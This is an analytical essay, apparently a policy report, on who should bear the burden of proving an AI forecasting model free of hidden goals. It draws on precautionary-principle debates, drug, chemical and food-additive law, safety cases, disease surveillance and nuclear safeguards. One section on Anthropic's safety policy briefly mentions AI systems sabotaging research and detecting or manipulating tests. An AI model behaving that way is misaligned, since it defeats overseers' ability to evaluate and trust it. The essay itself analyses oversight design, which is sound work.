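Hay and Spier make another point that applies better here, which is that who must produce evidence is logically separate from how confident the decision-maker has to be, because silence can itself be informative. If a defendant has a videotape of the incident and doesn't show it, the court can infer what is on it. The forecasting firm may have an audit instead. Suppose half of all applicants privately run the stronger audit, whether or not their models have goals, and publish only clean results. Of 1,000 applicants, 630 would stay silent, and about 263 of those would have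 a model with goals. A firm's silence would raise the regulator's estimate that its model has goals from 30 per cent to about 42. So it makes sense to expect the firm to produce its evidence, even if a predictor's training method gives the regulator a low starting estimate.

The standard also affects which systems firms build and which exemptions they apply for. Kaplow describes the basic trade-off as between deterring harmful conduct and chilling useful conduct. A lax standard for exemptions would encourage firms to apply for models they had trained to get results, and a strict one would discourage them from building predictors. Suppose 300 more firms, all with models that have goals, join the original 1,000 applicants because an exemption looks easy to get. The stronger audit, though unchanged, now clears 150 models with goals and 665 without, so about 18 per cent of its clean results are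 wrong, up from 10 per cent.

Kaplow thinks the medical comparison fits fairly closely where a legal rule regulates future conduct, but much less well where it influences what people do beforehand. An exemption does both. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow (2011) found that once a model allows for chilling, the best standard differs greatly from any rule based on the claim's probability. *B*/(*B* + *L*) is such a rule. It is sensible for deciding one application, but legislators choosing a standard for many years of applications also have to consider how firms will respond to it.

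One result from this literature favours the developer. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, found that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. The dispute over the forecasting model is largely about how the firm trained it, so by this reasoning the critic should bear the burden. That conflicts with the argument that developers who bear the burden will build models that are easier to examine. But Sanchirico's result presumably holds only if the opponent can produce evidence of bad behaviour when it exists, and critics without access usually can't.

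### The precautionary principle

All these calculations need a value for *p*, which depends on how sensitive the audits are, and nobody has a good estimate of that. If the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95, *p* after a clean result could be anywhere from about 2 to about 25 per cent. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the regulator should exempt the model at either end of that range, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the regulator should refuse at either end. But if the threshold is 20 per cent, the right decision depends on where in the range *p* falls, so the regulator needs some other reason to lean one way.

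The precautionary principle in environmental law is a well-known candidate. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 Earth Summit, contains a weak form of it. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. If the threat was serious and the agent rules were cost-effective, a regulator who followed this principle couldn't wait for critics to prove that the forecasting model has goals before applying the rules. But the Rio text doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone.

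The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. It doesn't set a standard of proof, though, and its effect depends heavily on which one is applied. If the firm must show that the absence of goals is 80 per cent probable, its task is demanding but possible. If it must show this with certainty, the threshold for *p* is zero and no trained network will ever qualify.

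Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle, taken literally, forbids every option. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but also delays drugs that would have saved lives, so the principle counts against both strict and lax testing. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In the forecasting dispute, a regulator who sees only the danger of hidden goals will think precaution requires refusal, but one who also sees customers moving to agents will find that precaution counts against refusal too. The term *S* accounts for Sunstein's objection in the calculation.

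The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting where the principle applies. He borrowed John Rawls's conditions for following *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes, which excludes merely imagined threats.

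The forecasting model meets the first condition fairly well. It meets the second if the firm would gain only lighter paperwork, but not if refusal would end a valuable product. Whether it meets the third depends on what the product can do, and a model that only shows numbers to an analyst probably fails it. Refusal would also not guarantee a better worst outcome if it sent customers to agents whose worst outcome is just as bad. On Gardiner's version, the principle would not apply to such a case. That answers the objection that the principle forbids everything, but it leaves the regulator without guidance.

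Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers a reply that is more useful to a regulator. Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also count against it. It is efficient if it is the less costly of the consistent options. Suppose the regulator acts on any plausible route to catastrophe. A hidden goal in the forecasting model may be one, but if refusing the exemption creates another by pushing customers towards unregulated agents, refusal alone is inconsistent. Refusing the exemption while also enforcing the rules on agents might be consistent.

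Steel's test requires the regulator to apply the same evidential standard to both dangers. A critic can't rely on speculation about hidden goals while demanding hard data on whether customers would switch, and the firm can't do the reverse. Sunstein himself came to accept special caution about catastrophes in *Laws of Fear* (2005), so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. All three would want the regulator to consider what the precaution itself might cause.

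### Claude Opus 4 and the policy since

In May 2025, Anthropic had to choose a default for a new model, Claude Opus 4, without knowing whether it could significantly help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The uncertainty was about the model's abilities, not its goals.

*Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy already required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a danger threshold and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been shown to be far enough below. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

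Omitting the safeguards when they were needed would have been a much worse mistake than adopting them unnecessarily. They included classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers, and limits on outgoing data that make the model's weights harder to steal. If they proved unnecessary, Anthropic would have spent somewhat more on computing and blocked some legitimate questions, but it would also have gained practice in running them. Without them, somebody might have used a dangerous model to help make a weapon. Because *B* was so small relative to *L*, even a modest probability of danger justified the safeguards.

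The precaution was also proportionate. Anthropic released the model immediately, ruled out the need for even stronger safeguards, and kept the option of removing the new ones if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The forecasting firm would similarly sell its model under the agent rules until the evidence supported an exemption. The comparison is limited because Anthropic was both applicant and regulator.

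Ruling out danger has become harder since then. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

Later that month it rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version had committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as those for Opus 4 on models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The danger closest to hidden goals is that AI systems might commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe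 much more likely. The policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that this won't happen. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because AI systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The stated reason is substitution: if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that situation *S* is close to zero, so the stricter threshold applies.

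The policy also makes the substitution argument harder to use. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals, it must report what it knows about their safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve the decision. A regulator could ask something similar of a forecasting firm that says its customers would otherwise use agents.

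Anthropic grades its conclusions in words, which are hard to compare with a numerical threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report supports this with four claims, none graded more strongly than "unlikely", so the conclusion depends on the claims being at least partly independent. A regulator with a threshold of 20 per cent could probably accept "very unlikely", but one with a threshold of 0.1 per cent would need a number.

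In November, Anthropic again acted without waiting for the evidence. It determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause covers only new models, so customers can keep using the existing ones, and fewer of them have a reason to switch to a competitor than if Anthropic had withdrawn its models from sale.

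## What happened when laws made producers prove safety?

Legislators have tried several ways of dividing the burden of proof for medicines, chemicals, workplaces and food, and some of these laws have been in force long enough to show how they worked. They differ in who must produce evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and what happens if the regulator does not respond. Regulators are often late, and when they are, the rule for a missing response decides the case.

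| Law | Who must produce evidence | Who loses in doubt | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–1962 | Maker, on safety | Maker, if the agency objects in time | The drug can go on sale |
| US drugs since 1962 | Maker, on safety and effectiveness | Maker | The drug stays off the market |
| New chemicals in the US, 1976–2016 | Mostly the agency | Agency | Production can begin |
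| New chemicals in the US since 2016 | Maker, if the agency needs more data | Maker | Production can't begin |
| Chemicals in the EU since 2007 | Maker | Maker if data are missing, otherwise usually the authorities | Production can begin |
| British workplaces since 1974 | Employer, once prosecutors have shown a risk | Employer | Work continues, since it needs no approval |
| British offshore platforms since 1992 | Operator | Operator | The platform can't operate |
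| US food ingredients "generally recognized as safe" | Maker, which need not show it to anyone | Agency | The ingredient can go on sale |

### Drugs

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to a timeline from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1999). The following year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required makers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to the agency's history of the Act.

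Applications didn't need FDA approval under the Act, though. They took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period. The maker had to produce evidence, but the drug could go on sale even if nobody at the FDA had read that evidence.

This nearly led to a second disaster. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data were thin and kept asking for more, and each request stopped the application from taking effect. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Americans largely escaped because one official kept objecting. If she had not, the law would have let the drug through.

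Congress changed the default in 1962. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may now sell a new drug unless an approval is in effect, so a drug stays off the market if the FDA doesn't act. The amendments also made companies prove that a drug works, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". According to the FDA's history of the amendments, the agency also had to review every drug introduced since 1938. In a 1973 Supreme Court opinion, Justice William Douglas described one group of these older products, capsules and syrups made from fruit skins. Their maker recommended them for complaints ranging from bleeding to ulcers, and applications for seven of them had taken effect in the 1950s.

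The review of older drugs took more than twenty years. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 (about 31 per cent) not effective. The 1938 Act had never required proof that drugs worked, so the earlier default on silence didn't cause these failures. But the figure gives some idea of how often sellers' claims fail when nobody has had to prove them.

This regime is slow and expensive. Cronin (2025), in *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, cites an average of twelve years and more than $200 million to develop a new drug and get it approved, and some other cost estimates are several times higher. About three-quarters of the drugs that reach clinical trials never get past them. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million in 2025. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without much improving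 their quality. Critics answered that the number had started to fall before 1962 and that it fell in other countries too. The size of the effect is still disputed, but some patients must have gone without drugs that would have helped them.

In 1992, Congress addressed the delays by charging applicants fees to pay for more reviewers, rather than going back to treating silence as approval. Over the next decade, review times fell by roughly half. A regulator of AI exemptions could do the same, at least for applicants that can afford such fees as easily as drug companies can.

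### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left the burden of proof largely with the government. A company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice before making a new chemical, but it didn't have to test the chemical first. If the EPA did nothing, production could begin. The agency could order tests, but usually only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large quantities would reach people or the environment. It therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could make a company look for more. A critic of the forecasting model would face the same problem if a law gave access to the model's weights only to people who had already found signs of a goal.

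In 2005 congressional auditors reported that only about 15 per cent of these notices contained any health or safety test data. Some 62,000 chemicals already in use had stayed on the market without review, and the EPA had restricted five of them in almost three decades. In 1989, after ten years of work, it tried to ban most uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. Since the EPA couldn't meet the standard for asbestos, it had little hope of meeting it for a chemical whose effects were less well known.

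A 2016 reform reversed the default for new chemicals. The EPA must now reach a finding on each one, and if it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict or forbid production. A company can no longer start production just because the EPA misses its 90-day deadline. Between 2017 and 2022, the EPA finished fewer than one in ten reviews on time. Manufacturers complain that these delays keep newer and possibly safer chemicals off the market while older ones stay on sale. This is the substitution problem again, and here the objection is fair. For existing chemicals, the EPA still has to show the risk itself, though the reform made this easier. In 2024 it banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported.

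The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, has a stricter slogan, "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical in a year must register it with safety data, and larger quantities require more data. But the company can start making or importing the chemical three weeks after filing unless the EU's chemicals agency objects. In that time the agency checks only that the file is complete, not the quality of the data. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances this way. In 2018 German government scientists reported that about a third of the files they had checked on the most heavily used chemicals lacked required information.

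So REACH mostly shifts the burden of production. If the data have been filed but people disagree about what they show, the authorities generally must demonstrate an unacceptable risk before restricting the chemical. The exception is a short list of especially hazardous substances, for which the user must apply for permission and show that the risk is under control or that the benefits outweigh it. REACH is still much better than the American law of 1976, because regulators at least have data to argue about. But a forecasting firm could satisfy a similar rule by submitting many test results, even if those tests would have missed a goal in its system.

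### Workplaces and oil platforms

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Prosecutors must prove that the employer exposed somebody to a risk. Section 40 then requires the employer to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable, which is unusual in criminal law because the prosecution normally has to prove everything. The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in 2002, partly because employers know best what they could have done. The employer only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities (a preponderance of the evidence), and can do so by showing that a further precaution would have cost far more than the risk justified.

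Section 40 is cheap to run because nobody has to approve a factory in advance. A law on AI could work similarly by letting the forecasting firm exempt itself and making it prove its claim if a case came to court. The weakness is that a skewed forecast is easier to overlook than an injured worker, so a case may never get there. Deaths at work have fallen from 651 employees in 1974 to fewer than 150 workers a year recently, but Britain also lost most of its mines and heavy industry in that time, and nobody can say how much section 40 contributed.

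For more dangerous workplaces, Parliament and the regulator came to want proof of safety beforehand. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and 167 men died. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the next shift switched the pump on without knowing this. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong. In the terms used for AI audits, the inspection had low sensitivity, so its clean result was weak evidence that the platform was safe.

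Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, concluded that operators should have to demonstrate the safety of their own platforms instead of waiting for inspectors to find faults. Regulations made in 1992 put this into effect. An operator must submit a safety case, and the platform can't operate until the Health and Safety Executive accepts it. The safety cases that researchers now propose for AI descend from regimes like this one. No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since. But none had happened before it either, so this is only weak evidence that safety cases work.

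The crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, is evidence of how safety cases fail. The aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air, most probably because leaked fuel touched a hot pipe. The design flaw was decades old, and the Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before the crash, should have caught it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left roughly 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified" while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The independent adviser signed off the safety case without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork confirming that belief.

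The Ministry of Defence had put the burden on the right party, but nobody enforced it. A forecasting firm whose model had answered questions for years without a known failure would be tempted to write its safety case the same way, and an overstretched regulator would be tempted to accept it. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that the people running the aircraft would write and use. That seems sensible, but someone outside the firm also has to try to prove the safety case wrong.

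### Food makers that exempt themselves

The closest parallel to an exemption for non-agentic systems comes from American food law. Until 1958, the FDA had to prove an ingredient harmful to get it off the market. That year, the Food Additives Amendment required makers to prove additives safe before selling them, but it exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, or *GRAS*. Cronin notes that legislators were thinking of ingredients like salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar.

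The exemption grew mainly because the FDA couldn't keep up with the work. According to the Government Accountability Office's audit *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010), the FDA published a list of GRAS substances in 1959. In 1969, doubts about cyclamates, a group of sweeteners on that list, prompted a full review, but it covered only slightly more than 400 substances. The FDA also ran a formal process for companies that wanted it to confirm a substance's status, but in 1997 it proposed replacing this with voluntary notices because the process took too much staff time. It finalized the change in 2016. A company can now decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS and put it in food without notifying the FDA.

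If a company does send a notice, the FDA may reply that it has no questions or that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for the claim. The company can also ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. GAO counted 274 notices from 1998 to 2008, of which 211 ended with no questions, 16 with an insufficient basis and 41 with a request to stop, while 6 were pending. A company that receives an unfavourable reply may still sell the ingredient. To stop the sales, the FDA has to take enforcement action and make its own case. The drug law of 1938 was stricter, because an objection kept the drug off the market.

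Companies have a reason to send notices anyway, because food manufacturers prefer to buy ingredients that the FDA has looked at. But the companies with the weakest evidence have the least to gain from sending one. The FDA can't draw conclusions from a company's silence, as a court can from a party's, if it has never heard of the company. An estimated 1,000 ingredients are in use without the agency's knowledge.

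GAO's audit also suggests how much it can matter whether a regulator's silence counts as approval. The FDA took longer than its target of 180 days on about a third of the notices. Suppose exemptions for non-agentic systems took effect automatically at a deadline, and the regulator missed it as often. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 with hidden goals, about 333 would get an exemption before anyone had examined them, including about 100 with hidden goals. The stronger audit, which catches three-quarters of such models, would miss 50 of the other 200. That would leave 150 models with hidden goals exempt, twice as many as if applicants had to wait for a decision. The true figure would probably be higher, because difficult cases take longest.

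### Who decides that an ingredient is safe

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) found that an employee of the manufacturer made 22 per cent of 451 GRAS determinations between 1997 and 2012. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) put that share at 30 per cent for 403 notices from 2015 to 2020. Another 13 per cent of those notices relied on an employee of a hired consultancy, and the remaining 57 per cent on a panel of experts that the company or its consultant had chosen.

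These panels had 732 seats in all, and the same seven people filled 46 per cent of them. In 2017 the FDA had published non-binding draft guidance advising companies to avoid standing panels and financial conflicts, but Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels in the next three years followed its recommendations.

Neltner worked for an environmental group that campaigns on this issue. A conflict of interest also doesn't show that an ingredient is harmful, and the seven experts may have been right every time. But the FDA learns almost nothing from a panel's approval if the panel would approve an ingredient whether or not it was safe. The forecasting firm could easily find three professors willing to certify that its model has no goals, and over the years the same three might certify every other firm's models.

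Cronin counts 756 GRAS notices between 2000 and 2022 against ten petitions for approval of a food additive, which shows that companies usually take the GRAS route when they can choose. Cronin also concludes that industry declared 98.7 per cent of new substances safe without agency review. That goes too far, because the FDA examined most of the notices it received, and the figure leaves out substances that companies never reported.

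The formal route didn't guarantee much testing either. According to research from 2013 that Cronin cites, 63.9 per cent of the additives the FDA had approved lacked any feeding study, compared with 61.8 per cent for GRAS notices. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since many approvals are old, but putting the burden on makers seems to have achieved little where the law let them meet it with so little testing.

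It is hard to say how much harm has resulted. FDA officials told GAO that they weren't very worried about ingredients they didn't know of, because GRAS substances generally pose a low risk. But GAO found that officials would struggle to trace an illness to one ingredient among many, particularly one they had never heard of. In one known case, the FDA associated tara flour with about 400 reports of illness, and the manufacturer voluntarily recalled the product. The FDA found no sign that the firm had ever reached a GRAS conclusion, the private assessment on which the exemption rests.

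### The reform of 2025 and 2026

At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained that the designation treats any new chemical "as innocent until proven guilty", as quoted in JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*. That March, as health secretary, he told the FDA to look for a way to end the practice. The agency published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on 11 August 2026 and is accepting comments until 9 December.

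The FDA's proposal would make notices compulsory, with some exceptions, but Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) explains that companies could still sell an ingredient before and during the review. For one year, they could file a shorter form without the safety data for ingredients already on sale. The FDA would consider a company's failure to file when deciding which products to examine first. The proposal is stricter about withdrawals. At present a company can withdraw a notice that is going badly without consequence, as happened with 231 of the 1,215 notices resolved so far. Under the proposal, a company whose review stopped early would not have met its duty to notify.

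Consumer Reports (2026) objects that notification isn't a safety review and wants companies to submit data before they sell. CSPI (2026), another consumer group, calls the proposal an important step but points to the lack of clear enforcement and to the thousands of chemicals already in food. It preferred a New York bill that would have made companies disclose their safety evidence. The state assembly passed the bill 106 to 32, but the governor vetoed it in November, according to Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026).

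Industry lawyers make a similar point from the other side. In *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, Harrison and Smith (2026) argue that only careful companies will file notices, since the FDA can't penalise a missing notice until it discovers the ingredient, and by then it no longer needs the notice. They add that the FDA had already identified some unsafe ingredients and done little beyond sending warning letters. They doubt that the rule is lawful, because in 2016 the agency conceded that it lacked "express statutory authority" to demand notices.

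Their argument about who will file seems right, but it supports heavier penalties as much as it supports leaving the rules unchanged. The FDA estimates that the rule would cost $10.5 million to $11.7 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of drug approval, and expects about 2,400 of the shorter filings for human food. The FDA would at least learn what is in the food supply. But it would still bear the burden of persuasion, and companies wouldn't even have to produce their evidence for older ingredients.

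A legislature that let AI developers classify their own systems as non-agentic might have the same trouble changing course later. After several years, hundreds of products would be exempt, companies would have built their businesses on them, and the regulator would lack the staff to review them all. A reversal is possible, since Congress made the FDA re-examine old drugs after 1962, but that followed the thalidomide disaster.

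### Harms that people can count

All these laws concern harms that people know how to measure. Two reviewers of a drug trial may disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks, but they can agree on how many patients died. Toxicologists can feed a chemical to rats at several doses and count the tumours, and engineers can measure a gas leak. Congress could therefore demand controlled trials in 1962 without first defining illness.

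A law requiring the forecasting firm to prove its model non-agentic would have no such measure to refer to. The GRAS test doesn't transfer either, because it depends on what qualified experts generally recognise, and AI experts don't generally recognise any capable model as free of goals.

Agreed measures also helped legislators see when a law was failing. Congress acted in 1938 after 107 deaths, and tara flour drew attention because hundreds of people fell ill. A wrongly exempted forecasting model might leave no such evidence.

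## How have other fields accepted proof of an absence?

Veterinary authorities declare countries free of a disease without testing every animal, and nuclear inspectors conclude that a state has no hidden uranium without searching every building. Both have had to decide what a party must show before others accept that something is absent.

### Countries free of a disease

A country free of foot-and-mouth disease can sell meat and live animals to buyers who would otherwise refuse them. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, an exporting country that claims this status must supply the evidence and give importing countries reasonable access to inspect and test. The burden of proof therefore falls on the country that benefits from the claim.

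The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) sets the standard for evidence that a country is free of an animal disease. According to WOAH's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), scientific methods can't establish with absolute certainty that a disease is absent. A country must instead show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the infection, "if present, is present in less than a specified proportion of the population". Epidemiologists call this proportion the *design prevalence*.

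Let *d* be the design prevalence, *s* the sensitivity of the test and *n* the number of animals that vets pick at random. Each animal has a probability *ds* of being infected and testing positive, so all *n* tests come back negative with probability (1 − *ds*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *ds*)^*n*

If *d* is 1 per cent and *s* is 0.9, testing 332 animals gives 95 per cent confidence. With a perfect test, 299 would be enough, close to the 300 given by the rule of three.

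| Design prevalence | Sensitivity of the test | Animals needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 332 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 3,328 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 11,982 |

A survey that finds no infection in 332 animals supports the claim that fewer than 1 per cent are infected, not that none are. In a national herd of a million cattle, 1,000 could be infected and the survey would still miss them about three times in four. Vets nevertheless treat "below 1 per cent" as good evidence for "none", because a contagious disease that had been in the country for some time would probably have spread further. The claim that a country is free of the disease is still easy to refute, since under WOAH's rules a single confirmed case is normally enough.

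An applicant who can choose the design prevalence can make weak evidence look much stronger. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* gives figures for a fatal brain disease of deer, based on samples from 109 Swedish deer farms. Assuming three of the farms had the disease, the samples had only a 12.8 per cent chance of revealing it if it affected 1 per cent of the deer on those farms, but a 43.4 per cent chance if it affected 5 per cent.

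The formula also assumes a random sample, and WOAH warns that infections usually cluster. Suppose 2 per cent of herds have the disease and half the animals in those herds are infected, so that 1 per cent of all animals are infected. Vets who took all 332 samples from ten herds would have an 82 per cent chance of visiting only uninfected herds.

Most countries have other evidence besides surveys, such as slaughterhouse inspections and farmers' reports of sick animals. Epidemiologists combine these sources with a *scenario tree*, a diagram of every path by which an infected animal could be detected. The branches show what kind of farm the animal lives on, how likely such farms are to be infected, whether anyone examines the animal and whether the test works. Epidemiologists multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths that end in detection. The total is the chance of detecting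 one infected animal, which they use to calculate the sensitivity of each source. They can also use the tree to decide which farms to test. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* describes how researchers in Switzerland used it to choose the cattle farms most at risk, which kept the sample small.

Suppose three independent sources would each reveal a disease within a year, if it were present, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability that all three would miss it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. If vets start at even odds that the country is free of the disease, a year without a case raises that probability to 83 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for a clean audit.

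That figure then declines, because the disease may arrive from abroad. If the risk of this is 5 per cent a year and surveillance stops, the probability of freedom from the disease falls to 64 per cent after five years. If surveillance continues and finds nothing, the probability reaches 95 per cent after the second year but levels off just below 99 per cent, however many more years pass without a detection.

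Even a careful estimate can mislead. *Combining information from surveys of several species* used scenario trees to combine ten years of tests for a fox tapeworm that can kill people. It concluded that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were very likely free of the tapeworm at the end of 2009. Early in 2011, Swedish vets found it in a fox, and a larger survey then suggested that about one fox in a thousand carried it. The tapeworm may have arrived after 2009, or it may already have been there at a level too low for the earlier tests to detect.

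When a disease is too hard to detect, regulators can accept a weaker claim than absence. Classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, has a long incubation period, and vets have no test for it in living animals. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, in 2013 the EU replaced its category of scrapie-free countries with one for countries where the risk of scrapie is "negligible".

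### Nuclear material that nobody has declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a harder job than vets, because a state hiding nuclear material will try to mislead inspectors. Most states without nuclear weapons have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare their nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. Iraq had such an agreement in the 1980s but still ran a secret weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places. Its board approved the model text in 1997.

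The access that a state grants limits what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) will conclude about it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that only a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force can receive the *broader conclusion* that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For a state without the protocol, the IAEA concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. This holds even if inspectors have seen nothing suspicious, because without the wider access that the protocol provides, the IAEA can't credibly assure anyone that nothing is hidden.

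To reach the broader conclusion, the IAEA checks whether the state's declarations and accounts are consistent with each other and with inspectors' findings, satellite images, environmental samples and other information. It must also deal with every anomaly. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out the plan for this search in states that already have the broader conclusion. Analysts list the routes by which the state could obtain enough material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and set the highest detection goals for routes that are quick and involve the most sensitive material.

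The IAEA reports that it found "no indication" of diverted or undeclared material, and draws its conclusion "on this basis". But it publishes no probability that its inspectors would have found a hidden plant if there had been one, so outsiders can't calculate how strongly the inspections support that conclusion, the way they could with a cattle survey.

The IAEA draws new conclusions every year. For 2025, according to the EU (2026), 75 states received the broader conclusion, while the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements. Ukraine did not receive it, because circumstances outside its control kept inspectors from checking some of its material, even though the IAEA found no sign of wrongdoing there. The IAEA also could not draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several sites, and the EU blamed Iran for not cooperating. The two cases are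 very different, but in both the IAEA withheld a conclusion because it couldn't check.

Once a state receives the broader conclusion, the IAEA can make routine checks at its declared sites less frequent and less intensive. This is similar to an exemption for AI developers, except that the inspections never stop.

### Iraq and South Africa

American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons twice, in opposite directions. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, recounts that in November 1990 analysts had detected no coordinated nuclear weapons programme and so expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb. They had treated finding nothing as evidence that there was no such programme, although their search was unlikely to find a hidden one.

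The second mistake followed partly from the first. The UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and give up the weapons under supervision, so Iraq bore the burden of showing that it had disarmed. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and couldn't document what had happened to them. In October 2002, the American agencies judged that Iraq probably still had chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes, partly because it had not accounted for stockpiles it had previously declared.

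The commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its history of deception. But it criticised analysts for letting the suspicion harden into a presumption and said they "shifted the burden of proof", requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some of them treated evidence against their view as a sign of concealment. For example, Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that matched those in its conventional rockets in size and material. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story" for a nuclear programme.

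The missing records were weak evidence that weapons remained, since Iraq would have lacked the records whether it had hidden the weapons or secretly destroyed them. But they gave the Security Council good reason to find that Iraq hadn't met its burden of proof and to continue the inspections. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, made this distinction in February 2003 when he warned the Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed.

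The United States and its allies invaded the following month. Their search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found a small number of old chemical munitions and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Even with the country under occupation, the team couldn't be certain. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate in October 2004 that he couldn't completely rule out hidden stocks, though he judged that there were none, RFE/RL reported.

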